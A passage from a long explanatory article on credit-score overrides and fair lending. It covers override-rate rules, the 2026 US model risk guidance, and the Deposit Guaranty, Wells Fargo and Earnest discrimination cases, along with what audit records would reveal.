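Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AR of 0.5, (AR + 1)/2 is 0.75, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674. Dividing by √2 gives 0.477, and Φ(−0.477) is about 31.7%. At an AR of 0.7 the rate is 23.2%, and at 0.9 it is 12.2%. Tasche got similar results from an example with 17 grades and no normal distributions, so he suggested the formula as a rule of thumb.

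An override rate above this bound indicates that either the experts are changing correct grades or the model is weaker than the bank believed. A rate below it is harder to interpret, since the experts may be missing errors or the model may be better than expected. At the end of each year, Tasche would also check whether the final grades separated defaulters from other borrowers at least as well as the model's own grades did. If they did much worse, the bank should change its rules on overrides.

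With an AR of 0.5 and a default rate of 5%, the 31.7% consists of the 1.6% of borrowers who default after a safe rating and the 30.1% who survive after a risky one. The bound is loose because an expert cannot pick out most of those survivors in advance. Tasche acknowledged this and said that experts should change the ratings only of borrowers whom the model has very clearly misclassified, so he offered the figure as a maximum and not a target.

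It works poorly for consumer loans. A consumer lender sets its cutoff by profit, and the lender in the earlier car-loan example would approve applicants with up to a 13.0% chance of default without a reviewer. If its average default rate were 5%, Tasche's line would be at 5%. The natural error rate would include many good customers with a 5% to 13% chance of default, whom the lender approves without an override. The year-end check would also be difficult because it would need outcomes for refused applicants.

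The bank with 10,000 applications has an override rate of 8.3% by Tasche's definition, which is below the bound even for a model with an AR of 0.9. But its low-side rate of 16.25% is well above the 10% in the supposed rule.

### April 2026: the guidance disappears

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued new guidance on models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix, the 2011 guidance and the OCC's handbook on model risk. The bulletin accompanies the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7.

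The new text does not use the word "override." The agencies mention "overlays" and adjustments, but these are changes to a model's output when it stops performing well, not an officer's decision on one applicant. They also mention documentation that helps a bank track "exceptions." The closest they come to discussing overrides is to note that, when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing its predictions with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgment. A bank could evaluate its loan officers' judgment the same way, but the agencies do not ask it to. They give no formula for override rates or method for counting decisions in a review band.

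The new guidance is also weaker in general. In 1997, the OCC addressed all national banks, listed what management "must" do and told examiners to follow up. In 2026, the agencies wrote that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism," although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

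The guidance covers ordinary statistical scores and simpler forms of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving." Its definition of a model also excludes simple fixed rules, such as a bank's rule against lending to people with recent bankruptcies.

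The agencies said they were responding to supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in technology, and wanted each bank to manage its models in proportion to their risk. These reasons don't explain why they dropped overrides. The OCC's only remark about the 1997 bulletin was that it predated the 2011 guidance and discussed credit score modeling.

The change fits a wider effort to reduce the burden on smaller banks. According to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025), the OCC had announced the previous October that it would no longer criticize a bank solely for how often or how broadly it validated its models. Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks* adds that, from January 2026, examiners no longer had to assess community banks' fair-lending risk on a recurring schedule.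 Disparate treatment remained illegal, but these banks lost a regular check on discrimination a few months before the OCC withdrew its advice on override comparisons.

Critics paid more attention to the gap on AI. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, themselves. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face the risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to a broader set of changes. She urged the three agencies to rescind policies that curb examiners' powers, arguing that these policies would leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

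### What examiners still ask

In April 2026, the agencies also promised a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on model risk and banks' use of AI. It was still a plan on June 12, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there is no sign that the agencies had published it by December. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology.

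Examiners meanwhile began to ask about human oversight of AI. CNA's unnamed sources said that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. By October, all three agencies were asking whether banks could audit the decisions of AI agents and whether people were still involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

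On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review generative and agentic AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the higher-consequence uses that may get closer attention. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that for such uses, examiners may consider whether human overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping records that let them reconstruct an AI system's significant actions.

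The framework creates no new requirements, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that the framework does not target traditional models. An OCC examiner therefore has a detailed list of questions about human control of an AI agent that approves loans, but for a conventional credit score that loan officers can override, the examiner has only the April guidance, which does not mention overrides.

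The FDIC's 2007 chapter on credit card lending tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that managers read the override reports and track performance, and determine whether overrides have affected the bank's loan quality. But its passage on overrides gives no formula for the override rate and doesn't explain how to count the review band. The bank in the example could therefore report a low-side rate of either 2% or 16.25% without contradicting the chapter.

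## Deposit Guaranty National Bank: officers' overrides and race

In 1997, the year the OCC published its advice on overrides, its examiners began to look into Deposit Guaranty National Bank, whose loan officers often overrode credit scores. The bank had branches in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. The examiners came to suspect that it was discriminating against Black applicants for home improvement loans, and the OCC referred the matter to the Department of Justice. The department sued on September 29, 1999, and settled the same day. According to the department's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999), this was its first case about lending decisions that relied partly on a credit score.

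The Department of Justice's *Complaint* covers January 1995 to April 1998. During that time the bank used a custom score for about two-thirds of its applications for home improvement loans, which averaged around $5,000. The score combined the applicant's credit history with items from the application form, such as income and time in the current job. Branch officers could refuse applicants who passed and approve applicants who failed.

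The department did not object to overrides as such. The Department of Justice's *Fair Lending Enforcement Program* (2001) gives an example of a legitimate one, in which a bank refuses someone with a passing score who once defaulted on a loan from the same bank. It objected to the way Deposit Guaranty ran its system, and alleged four failings:

- Many decisions were inconsistent with the applicants' scores.
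- Individual loan officers, not a central office, had the authority to decide.
- Officers applied the criteria inconsistently and documented them poorly.
- The bank did not monitor the decisions adequately.

A bank could have all four failings without discriminating against anyone. The most specific charge of discrimination is in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, which alleges that officers refused Black applicants with passing scores more often than similar white applicants, and approved Black applicants with failing scores less often.

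The bank denied this. It believed nondiscriminatory reasons explained the differences and settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation. No court ruled on the merits. Nash (2008), in *United States v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank*, lists the case as opened and closed on the same day. Some later accounts, including the FDIC's 2005 article for examiners, *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems*, describe the racial pattern in the overrides as if it were proven.

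The department called the discrimination intentional, which makes this a disparate treatment case. Examiners still look for disparate treatment, but in July 2025 the OCC removed references to disparate impact from *Fair Lending* (2023), its booklet for examiners. Alix, research director at Bank Director, reports that in August 2025 the FDIC announced it would consider only disparate treatment.

### What the refusal rates measure

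From 1995 through 1997, the bank processed at least 8,110 home improvement applications from Black and white applicants.

| Applicants | Applications | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,513 | 493 | 8.9% |
| Black | 2,597 | 830 | 32.0% |

The bank refused Black applicants about 3.6 times as often. But these figures, which it reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, include the third of applications that it did not score, where officers had no score to override. If the bank scored exactly two-thirds of the Black applicants, an overall refusal rate of 32% could result from refusing 20% of those it scored and 56% of the others, or 38% of those it scored and 20% of the others. The raw rates also include refusals that followed a failing score and so involved no override.

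The department's main statistical claim covered only the scored loans. It alleged that, after controlling for the bank's other race-neutral criteria, Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants. This is much better evidence than the raw rates, but it combines high-side and low-side overrides. The department did not publish separate rates for the two, the number of overrides, or the bank's cutoff.

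The FDIC later told examiners to analyze low-side and high-side overrides separately. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants with similar files all score just below a cutoff, and officers approve 60 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black ones. Black applicants are then twice as likely to be refused, although every refusal is consistent with the score. A bank that checked only high-side overrides, in which officers refuse applicants who passed the cutoff, would miss this disparity.

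### How investigators reconstructed the pattern

Officers had documented their criteria poorly, so investigators could not rely on the files to explain each override. But the bank still had the scores, application data and decisions, and its reports to the government included each applicant's race. With those records, an analyst can test whether race predicts refusal among otherwise similar applicants. The Department of Justice reviewed the OCC's analysis along with the scores and files of applicants subject to the override system.

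The OCC's *Appeal of Potential Violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1999), in which the agency's ombudsman summarizes an appeal by an unnamed "large bank," probably gives a fuller account. The loan type, the timing and some of the wording match, including the observation that staff did not "strictly adhere" to the scoring system, but the bank's identity is still an inference. According to the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress* (2000), the department was also investigating another bank's refusals of minority applicants for home improvement loans.

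The examiners in the appeal first compared the files of Black and white applicants, with inconclusive results. The bank's underwriters used "multiple and varying criteria", so it must have been hard to find two files that differed only in race. The examiners then ran a regression on a sample of applications to estimate how much each factor changed the chance of refusal when the other factors stayed the same. Race was a significant factor, and Black applicants were about four times more likely to be refused than similar white applicants.

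If this was Deposit Guaranty, the difference between "about four times" and "at least three times" may only reflect a different choice of measure. Regressions of this kind often report odds. If a bank refuses 10% of white applicants, their odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Four times those odds is 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of refusal, which is about three times as likely. The OCC did not explain which measure it used.

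The bank argued that the model left out two key underwriting factors, and that the OCC had sampled too many refused minority applicants and picked them by the reason for refusal. It pointed out that leaving out one minority application made the result insignificant at the 95% level, and complained that the OCC had found no comparably unqualified white applicants who got loans. Two analyses that the bank commissioned or prepared found no discrimination. The ombudsman was not persuaded that the OCC was wrong and let the referral go ahead, but he had to decide only whether there was "reason to believe" that the bank had discriminated.

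The objection about the single application deserves some weight, because a result that depends on one file is close to the borderline. But losing significance at 95% is not evidence that the bank treated people equally. The objection about missing factors is harder to settle. If an officer refused someone because of a doubtful employer and did not write it down, no regression can take that into account, and the bank could not prove that this was the reason. A proper override log would have helped whichever side was right.

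The reconstruction also depended on knowing each applicant's race. Lenders generally did not have that information for other consumer loans, and in 1999 the Department of Justice and other agencies supported a proposal to let lenders collect it voluntarily. An investigator who suspected the same pattern in car loans would have had to estimate each applicant's race.

### A second review for every refusal

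First American, a Nashville banking company, bought Deposit Guaranty in May 1998 and took authority over home improvement loans away from the branches. In the settlement, it agreed mainly to keep its existing system and to give the government 15 days' notice of any substantial change. It also accepted a permanent ban on the old scoring system and underwriting process, although the department had not alleged that the score itself was biased.

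Under the new system, a central unit made the first decision, so branch officers could no longer override scores as they saw fit, and one group applied one set of criteria. But the central unit could not see how the branch had treated the applicant beforehand. In earlier cases against lenders such as Decatur Federal and Northern Trust, the Department of Justice had found that employees helped white applicants explain bad marks on their credit reports but did not do the same for minority applicants. A central underwriter would see only that the minority applicants' files were weaker.

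Every refusal then went to senior underwriters for a second review, regardless of the applicant's race or how far they were from the cutoff. Some earlier settlements had required this only for minority applicants. The workload was manageable, since the bank's 1,323 refusals over three years come to eight or nine a week.

A senior reviewer could catch an unjustified high-side override, or notice that an applicant with a failing score had strengths that the score left out. Favoritism in approvals was harder to catch. If an underwriter approved a white applicant who scored just below the cutoff and refused a Black applicant with an equivalent file, the senior reviewer would get only the Black applicant's file, and the refusal would look correct.

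Reviewers may also defer to the first decision. In *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, a 2002 essay collection from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee complained that some second reviews were "merely affirming" the initial refusal. The settlement did not require the bank to report how often senior reviewers changed a decision, which would have been the obvious way to check for such deference.

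### Checks on the whole set of decisions

A committee of senior underwriters and credit managers met weekly to check the decisions, including approvals, for consistency. It compared the loan product, amount and term, the custom and bureau scores, and the initial reasons for refusal. At the bank's earlier volumes, the committee would have reviewed about 52 applications a week, few enough to notice the two applicants in the example if both applied in the same week, but it would probably have missed them if they had applied two months apart. Eight or nine refusals a week are also too few to tell a racial pattern from chance.

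Every month, the bank compared outcomes by race and type of loan in each market, and a board committee reviewed the analysis every quarter. The analysis would have picked up the 3.6-fold difference in refusal rates, but it could not have shown whether the officers, the score or the applicants' finances were responsible. Deposit Guaranty had already been reporting the underlying figures to the government, so the analysis was useful only if the directors were willing to ask for an explanation.

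The bank also had to cap the percentage of scores that its staff could override, but the settlement does not specify the cap. A cap limits the number of overrides but does not control who benefits from them. If a bank scores 1,000 applicants and allows 5% overrides, its underwriters could use all 50 to approve white applicants with failing scores and still comply. A lender can also keep its own override count low by letting others make those decisions. Dan Immergluck, a researcher who contributed to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis collection, warned that lenders might in effect "outsource" discriminatory overrides to mortgage brokers.

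Only a few senior managers could make policy overrides, though the department's press release describes this limit as covering all overrides. The FDIC concluded that, in general, the risk of discrimination rises with the number of staff with override authority. Concentrating that authority also makes an audit easier. If 40 officers make five overrides each, there are too few per officer to show whether any one of them is biased, but if two managers make 100 each, a pattern may appear. But one biased manager can then affect applicants at every branch.

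The alleged discrimination lasted three years and four months. The bank had to keep its application records and compliance analyses for three years and let the government inspect them on ten business days' notice. The court's authority over the settlement lasted for the same three years unless the government asked for longer.

Surprisingly, the settlement did not explicitly require a written reason for each override, even though the department had complained about poor documentation. The weekly committee looked at reasons for refusal, so a low-side approval could still go unexplained.

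The $3 million fund compensated people for past refusals but did nothing to detect new ones. The Department of Justice calculated the amount by allowing an average of $12,000 for each refused application, more than twice the average loan. It expected to compensate about 250 people, far fewer than the 830 refusals in the table, partly because the case did not cover unscored loans. The bank had to provide a complete electronic file of its applications within ten days so that the department could decide whom to pay. The complaint had also asked for punitive damages and a civil penalty, but the settlement included neither. According to American Banker's *Fair-Lending Suit Will Cost Tenn. Banking Company $3M*, a reserve that existed when First American bought the bank covered the payment.

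### Central control and the value of discretion

Taking overrides away from branch officers also has a drawback. Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis collection that minority and lower-income applicants more often have unusual files that lenders cannot assess with a score, such as those with missed payments caused by a past illness. If lenders cut back on human judgment because they fear bias, he wrote, these applicants will lose the most. He was writing about mortgages, where he thought lenders should use a score only to sort applications into yes, no and maybe.

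Collins, Harvey and Nigro, in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, studied 2,266 applications for home improvement loans that an unnamed regional lender received in 1996. The lender refused 47.6% of applicants with below-median incomes and 24.1% of the rest, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. If it had followed its custom score strictly and refused the same number of people overall, the gap would have been more than 30 points. A strict cap on overrides could therefore have made refusals more unequal at this lender. The study compared applicants by income, not race. It also had no repayment records, so it could not show whether the lender's departures from the score were good decisions.

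First American's system moved discretion from the branches to a smaller group of people whose decisions were easier to compare. The person who could approve a loan might never speak to the applicant, so the outcome for someone with an unusual file depended heavily on whether the branch had passed on the facts that made it unusual.

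## Wells Fargo: mortgage applicants sorted into closer review

The mortgage applicants who sued Wells Fargo in 2022 objected to the bank's scoring system itself, whereas the government's objection at Deposit Guaranty was to the way loan officers departed from a credit score. The applicants alleged that Wells Fargo's system put a disproportionate share of minority applicants into worse risk classes, and that the bank examined these applicants more closely, kept them waiting and refused more of them. Wells Fargo replied that employees called underwriters made every decision. Part of the dispute was about applicants whom the bank refused after software had approved them.

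### What "refer" means on a mortgage

US lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to buy home loans. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against default on other mortgages. Lenders assess these loans with an automated underwriting system, software that evaluates a whole application and recommends approving it or referring it to a person. The FHA's version, TOTAL, is a scorecard that lenders run inside another such system.

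| Tool | Favorable result | Referral to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter | Approve | Refer with Caution |
| Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor | Accept | Caution |
| FHA's TOTAL scorecard | Accept | Refer |

A referral is not a refusal. It means that the lender can't rely on the software's assessment and needs an underwriter to evaluate the application under the rules for manual underwriting. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* sets out what a lender should do after a "Refer with Caution":

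1. Check whether the credit report is accurate.
2. Look for relevant information that the software did not have, and for extenuating circumstances behind any serious credit problems.
3. Correct the data and submit the application again.
4. If the result is the same, consider underwriting the loan manually, provided that the type of loan allows it.

The first step matters because Desktop Underwriter can count other people's debts. According to Fannie Mae, its risk assessment uses accounts on the credit report even when they may not belong to the applicant.

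The fourth step is optional, so a lender can refuse the applicant instead. If the lender underwrites the loan manually because of significant errors in the credit report, it must mark the loan with code 343 when delivering it to Fannie Mae. The code records why a person took over from the software, but only for loans that the lender makes and sells, so there is no matching record for an applicant whom the lender refused because of the same kind of error.

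Referral can also change the standard an applicant has to meet. For manually underwritten loans, Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) limits monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, to 36% of income, with some exceptions. The software can approve higher ratios. An applicant who earns $6,000 a month and would owe $2,500 has a ratio of about 42%, which may be acceptable with an "Approve" but needs an exception after a referral.

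The software's approval does not bind the lender either. An underwriter may find that the applicant's income is lower than reported, or that the house is worth less than the price. The lender may also have stricter rules of its own. A refusal after an "Approve" therefore does not prove that an underwriter disagreed with the software.

### How Wells Fargo classified applications

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes the bank's system in some detail. Judge James Donato relied mainly on declarations from the bank, and the plaintiffs did not dispute those facts. The system had three parts:

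- CORE, short for "Common Opportunities Results Experiences," is a program that guides staff through an application. It stores the data and displays results, but does not make lending decisions.
- The Risk Engine applies tens of thousands of rules. One part of it, with 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes, assigned each application to a credit risk class.
- The Enhanced Credit Score (ECS) is a pair of scorecards, one for government loans and one for conventional loans. Each turns items such as credit report data into a number, which the bank then translates into a risk class.

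The bank says each scorecard fits on two or three sheets of paper, uses no artificial intelligence, and is simple enough for someone to calculate a score by hand. Many of the Risk Engine's rules are policy rules, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for certain fixed-rate purchase loans.

Underwriters saw some of the Risk Engine's results in CORE, along with "risk insight messages" that the ECS produced. The bank told them that the Risk Engine never supersedes their judgment. An underwriter who sees a poor risk class and several warnings may still examine a file more closely or ask for more documents, but it is uncertain whether this happened. The order describes no rule that sent worse risk classes to stricter reviewers, and it contains no figures on how long each class waited. Law360's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* lists "more scrutiny" among the plaintiffs' accusations,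 but the court never ruled on whether it occurred.

### The applicants' case

Christopher Williams, a Black borrower from Georgia, filed the first suit in February 2022. More suits followed after Bloomberg analyzed refinancing applications from 2020. Inman's *Wells Fargo discrimination suit ends in $100M homebuyer fund* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo had approved 47% of Black homeowners who completed an application and 72% of white homeowners. Other lenders together approved 71% of Black borrowers' applications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*.

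These raw approval rates don't account for differences in income, debts or credit history. The comparison with other lenders is still striking, because those lenders had access to the same outside software. Wells Fargo's Black applicants could have had weaker applications on average than other lenders' Black applicants, or the bank could have applied stricter standards. The approval rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

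Judge Donato combined the six cases in January 2023. At first, the plaintiffs wanted to represent minority applicants since January 2018 whom the bank had refused, charged more or processed more slowly than similar white applicants. They later focused their damages claims on applicants whom the bank refused despite a favorable automated result. These were purchase and refinance applicants approved by outside software or the ECS, and home-equity credit line applicants approved by the bank's own system. The plaintiffs expected at least 119,100 people to qualify.

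The narrower definition sensibly excluded people with obviously weak applications, but it also dropped the separate claim about delay, the harm most directly connected with routing. Someone who waited for months and then got a loan was no longer part of the proposed damages classes.

The class definition also only partly matched the plaintiffs' theory that the ECS and CORE put minority applicants in worse risk classes, which led to refusals. The ECS had approved some members of the proposed class, so something after the score seems to have caused their refusal, perhaps a policy rule or an underwriter's judgment. The theory better fits applicants whom outside software approved but the bank's own system put in a poor risk class.

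### What the experts disagreed about

The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, ran a regression that controlled for key underwriting factors and found a statistically significant difference in approval rates in favor of white applicants, both among all applicants and in the proposed classes. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, did not substantially dispute the method or the disparity.

Courchane objected that the regression could not explain why the bank had refused anyone. She said someone would have to read at least a sample of files to see whether the refusals had legitimate reasons. A legitimate reason, such as a low appraisal, might not be among the factors in the regression.

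File review can answer part of this objection, but a reviewer who finds a valid reason for refusing a minority applicant also needs to know whether underwriters overlooked the same problem for white applicants. If the bank requested extra documents mainly from people in worse risk classes, it would find more problems in their files. Every refusal could then have a valid reason even though the bank had examined one group more closely.

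The plaintiffs came closest to identifying a mechanism when they cited the bank's own analysis, which they said had found three possible proxies for race in the ECS: major negative items on the credit report, the average age of the applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. Average account age is an obvious concern for people with thin credit files, but each of the three items may also predict default. The plaintiffs also said that the bank could not identify the cause of the disparity. The judge answered that the plaintiffs, not the bank, had to produce evidence of the cause.

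### Why the judge refused to certify a class

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. The court must first certify the class, which requires a common question whose answer would resolve a central issue for all members at once. On August 5, 2025, Judge Donato refused to certify any of the proposed classes because the plaintiffs had not shown that such a question existed.

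The plaintiffs argued disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The parties agreed that such a claim has three steps. First, the plaintiffs show that a policy caused a disproportionate harm. The defendant can then rebut the facts or show a legitimate reason for the policy. Finally, the plaintiffs can point to an alternative that would do less harm and serve the defendant's goals equally well.

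The plaintiffs failed at the first step. Besides a statistical disparity, courts require "robust causality," meaning evidence that the challenged policy produced the disparity. The plaintiffs had shown that every application went through the system and that minority applicants had lower approval rates, but in the judge's view they had no evidence connecting the two. He added that applicants were less likely to share a common reason for refusal when a decision involved up to 14,000 rules.

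The role of human underwriters further weakened the plaintiffs' claim. The plaintiffs accepted that a person made the final decision, but argued that a policy can have a disparate impact even when employees have some discretion. Judge Donato relied on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which the Supreme Court in 2011 rejected a class of female employees who challenged local managers' decisions on pay and promotion. The Supreme Court had asked for some "glue" to hold the reasons for those decisions together. Judge Donato wrote that without it, the Wells Fargo applicants could not get a common answer to the question "why was I denied."

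His point about the number of rules is less persuasive than his point about causation. The bank applied the same system to everyone, and the scorecards at the center of the complaint fit on a few sheets of paper. Even a long list of uniform rules can have a common effect, but the plaintiffs still had to measure it, and their regression measured only the final approvals.

The ruling did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Dennis Ellis, told National Mortgage News in *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case* that the regression showed that the bank's use of its scoring model was discriminatory, and that the bank might avoid accountability because of a procedural issue. Wells Fargo has consistently denied discriminating. By then the two sides had reviewed more than 160,000 documents and questioned 42 witnesses, and the plaintiffs had spent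 at least $3 million on experts.

### After the ruling

The plaintiffs' attempt to appeal before trial failed in January 2026, according to *Note 12*, on legal actions, in Wells Fargo's 2025 annual report. Judge Donato had said he would rule on the bank's request for summary judgment, which could end the case without a trial, and would set a trial of the plaintiffs' individual claims if it did not. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026, and there is no sign of a later ruling on the merits.

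A related shareholder lawsuit over the bank's hiring and lending did end in a settlement. Another judge approved the $110 million agreement in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026). It includes $100 million in mortgage assistance for low- and moderate-income borrowers and a $10 million insurance payment to the company. The bank again denied wrongdoing. The agreement does not establish why the bank refused any particular applicant, and the assistance is not compensation for the people in the proposed class.

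The law has also become less favorable to claims like this. Wells Fargo did not dispute that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the opposite view in its 2026 rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued the same in a Fifth Circuit appeal, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), where the court upheld a ruling for the defendants in August. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court recognized in 2015, but people refused a car loan or credit card cannot use that act.

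### How fair reviewers can produce unequal results

Routing can put a group at a disadvantage even if every underwriter treats applicants alike. Suppose a lender sends some applications to a quick check and others to a full review. The quick check takes 20 days and has a 95% approval rate. The full review takes 50 days and has a 75% approval rate. These figures are the same for Black and white applicants, but the software sends 50% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants to full review.

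| Applicants | Sent to full review | Overall approval rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 91% | 26 days |
| Black | 50% | 85% | 35 days |

An auditor who compares applicants within each route will find no racial difference in approvals or waiting times. The gaps of six percentage points and nine days appear only when the auditor combines the routes.

Whether the gaps are justified depends on why applicants were sent down different routes. If those in full review are riskier, the lender has a reason to examine them more closely and may be right to refuse more of them. If the software sends equally safe applicants to full review because their accounts are newer, the extra burden has little justification. Some of these applicants would get loans on the quick route but abandon the full review, or fail it over a minor discrepancy that a quick check would have missed.

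Delays can cost money even for applicants who get the loan, because lenders usually hold a mortgage rate for a limited time and may charge to extend it. Customers have separately accused Wells Fargo of wrongly charging these fees when closings ran late. Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Cert. Bid In Rate-Lock Extension Fee Suit* reports that a judge refused to certify those customers as a class because deciding whether the bank or the borrower had caused each delay would require reviewing every file.

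Applicants have difficulty suing a lender over how it routes applications when underwriters make the final decisions. If applicants blame the software, the lender can point out that a person made the decision. If they blame the underwriters, they have to find something that connects thousands of separate judgments. There are good reasons to have a person decide, but doing so also spreads the evidence across those judgments. Government agencies have an advantage because they can sue without certifying a class, as the Department of Justice did in the Deposit Guaranty case.

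### Records of route, time and reason

An override log would not have been enough for the Wells Fargo applicants because it omits refusals that agree with the score and does not show who waited longest. The full audit trail would need at least the following.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The points for each item in the score, and the resulting risk class | Whether newer accounts or recent inquiries moved more minority applicants into worse classes |
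| Each automated recommendation, with its source and date | Whether a refusal went against the bank's own score, outside software or both |
| The type of review, the reviewer and the documents requested | Whether a worse class led to closer scrutiny |
| The start and end of each step, and who caused any delay | Whether minority applicants waited longer because of the bank |
| The specific reason for refusal, and the facts or rule behind it | Whether many applicants were refused for the same reason |

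Wells Fargo already stored application data, some of the Risk Engine's results and the final decisions in CORE. The harder task is to link those records so that a reviewer can trace an item in the score to an underwriter's refusal.

With suitable records, an analyst could estimate that chain in two steps. First, they would recalculate past scores without a disputed item, such as average account age, and count how many people change class. Then they would compare approval rates for applicants just above and just below the boundary between two classes. These applicants should have nearly the same finances on average, so a sudden drop in approvals at the boundary would suggest that the class itself affected underwriters' decisions.

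Suppose removing account age moves 400 more minority applicants into a better class than into a worse one, and the approval rate is 90% just above the boundary and 82% just below it. Including account age would then add about 32 refusals (400 × 8%). This assumes the effect at the boundary applies to all 400, which it may not. The lender would also have to check whether the score still predicted default well without account age. If it did, the plaintiffs could propose that version of the score as the less harmful alternative in the third step of a disparate-impact claim.

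Such an analysis would give a court common evidence about cause, although it could not identify which 32 people would have received a loan. Specific reason codes might help define a smaller class. For example, if the bank refused 3,000 applicants under one rule about recent inquiries, they would all have much the same answer to "why was I denied." But the records could also help the bank by showing that the refusals had thousands of unrelated, well-documented causes.

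### How much of the racial gap is in the software's recommendation

The largest question behind the lawsuit is how much automated assessments and lenders each contribute to racial gaps in mortgage refusals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) studied this in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, using confidential federal data on mortgage applications. The data included each applicant's main risk factors, the automated underwriting system's recommendation and the lender's final decision. The underwriting software does not use an applicant's race.

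Bhutta and colleagues found that minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their resources or property, and were less likely to get an automated approval. In a 2021 version of the study, they concluded that the software's recommendations explained only part of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, because lenders often set tougher standards than the software. Adding applicants' observable risk factors to the comparison explained most of the gap, leaving a difference of 1 to 2 percentage points.

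Underwriters see information that researchers do not, which could explain the remaining difference without discrimination. The study used the software to test for this. Suppose two groups look identical in the researchers' data, but the software approves 90% of one and 88% of the other. Since the software does not use race, the two-point difference must come from some other information, such as the timing of late payments. A lender may have reacted to the same information. Bhutta and colleagues found that these hidden risk factors explained at least some of the remaining gap.

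The 2024 version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* concluded that differential treatment had recently played a more limited role in refusals than earlier research suggested. That earlier research includes work covering 2009 to 2015, summarized in NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*. It found that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference, and it attributed the gap to biased loan officers. It also found that discrimination declined over the period, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real change. The later study's better risk data may also explain some of it.

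Bhutta and colleagues' findings weaken the idea that biased underwriters cause most of the racial gap in refusals. They are much weaker evidence against the Wells Fargo plaintiffs' complaint, which was about the scoring. The study compares people with the same credit scores and automated recommendations, so it treats those assessments as legitimate measures of risk. If a score gives too much weight to the age of an applicant's accounts, the resulting refusals count as part of the explained gap.

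The study also measures refusals, not waiting times or requests for documents, so an applicant who gets a "Refer with Caution," spends two months answering questions and then gets the loan counts as an approval. Because the estimate is an average over many lenders, a remaining gap of 1 or 2 points does not rule out a much larger one at a single bank.

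## Earnest Operations: human exceptions at an algorithmic lender

The Wells Fargo applicants could not show how much of their disadvantage came from software and how much from underwriters. Massachusetts objected to both when it investigated Earnest Operations, a company that makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. On July 10, 2025, the state announced a $2.5 million settlement of allegations about an automatic refusal rule, a scoring model, and underwriters who could override the model without recording why.

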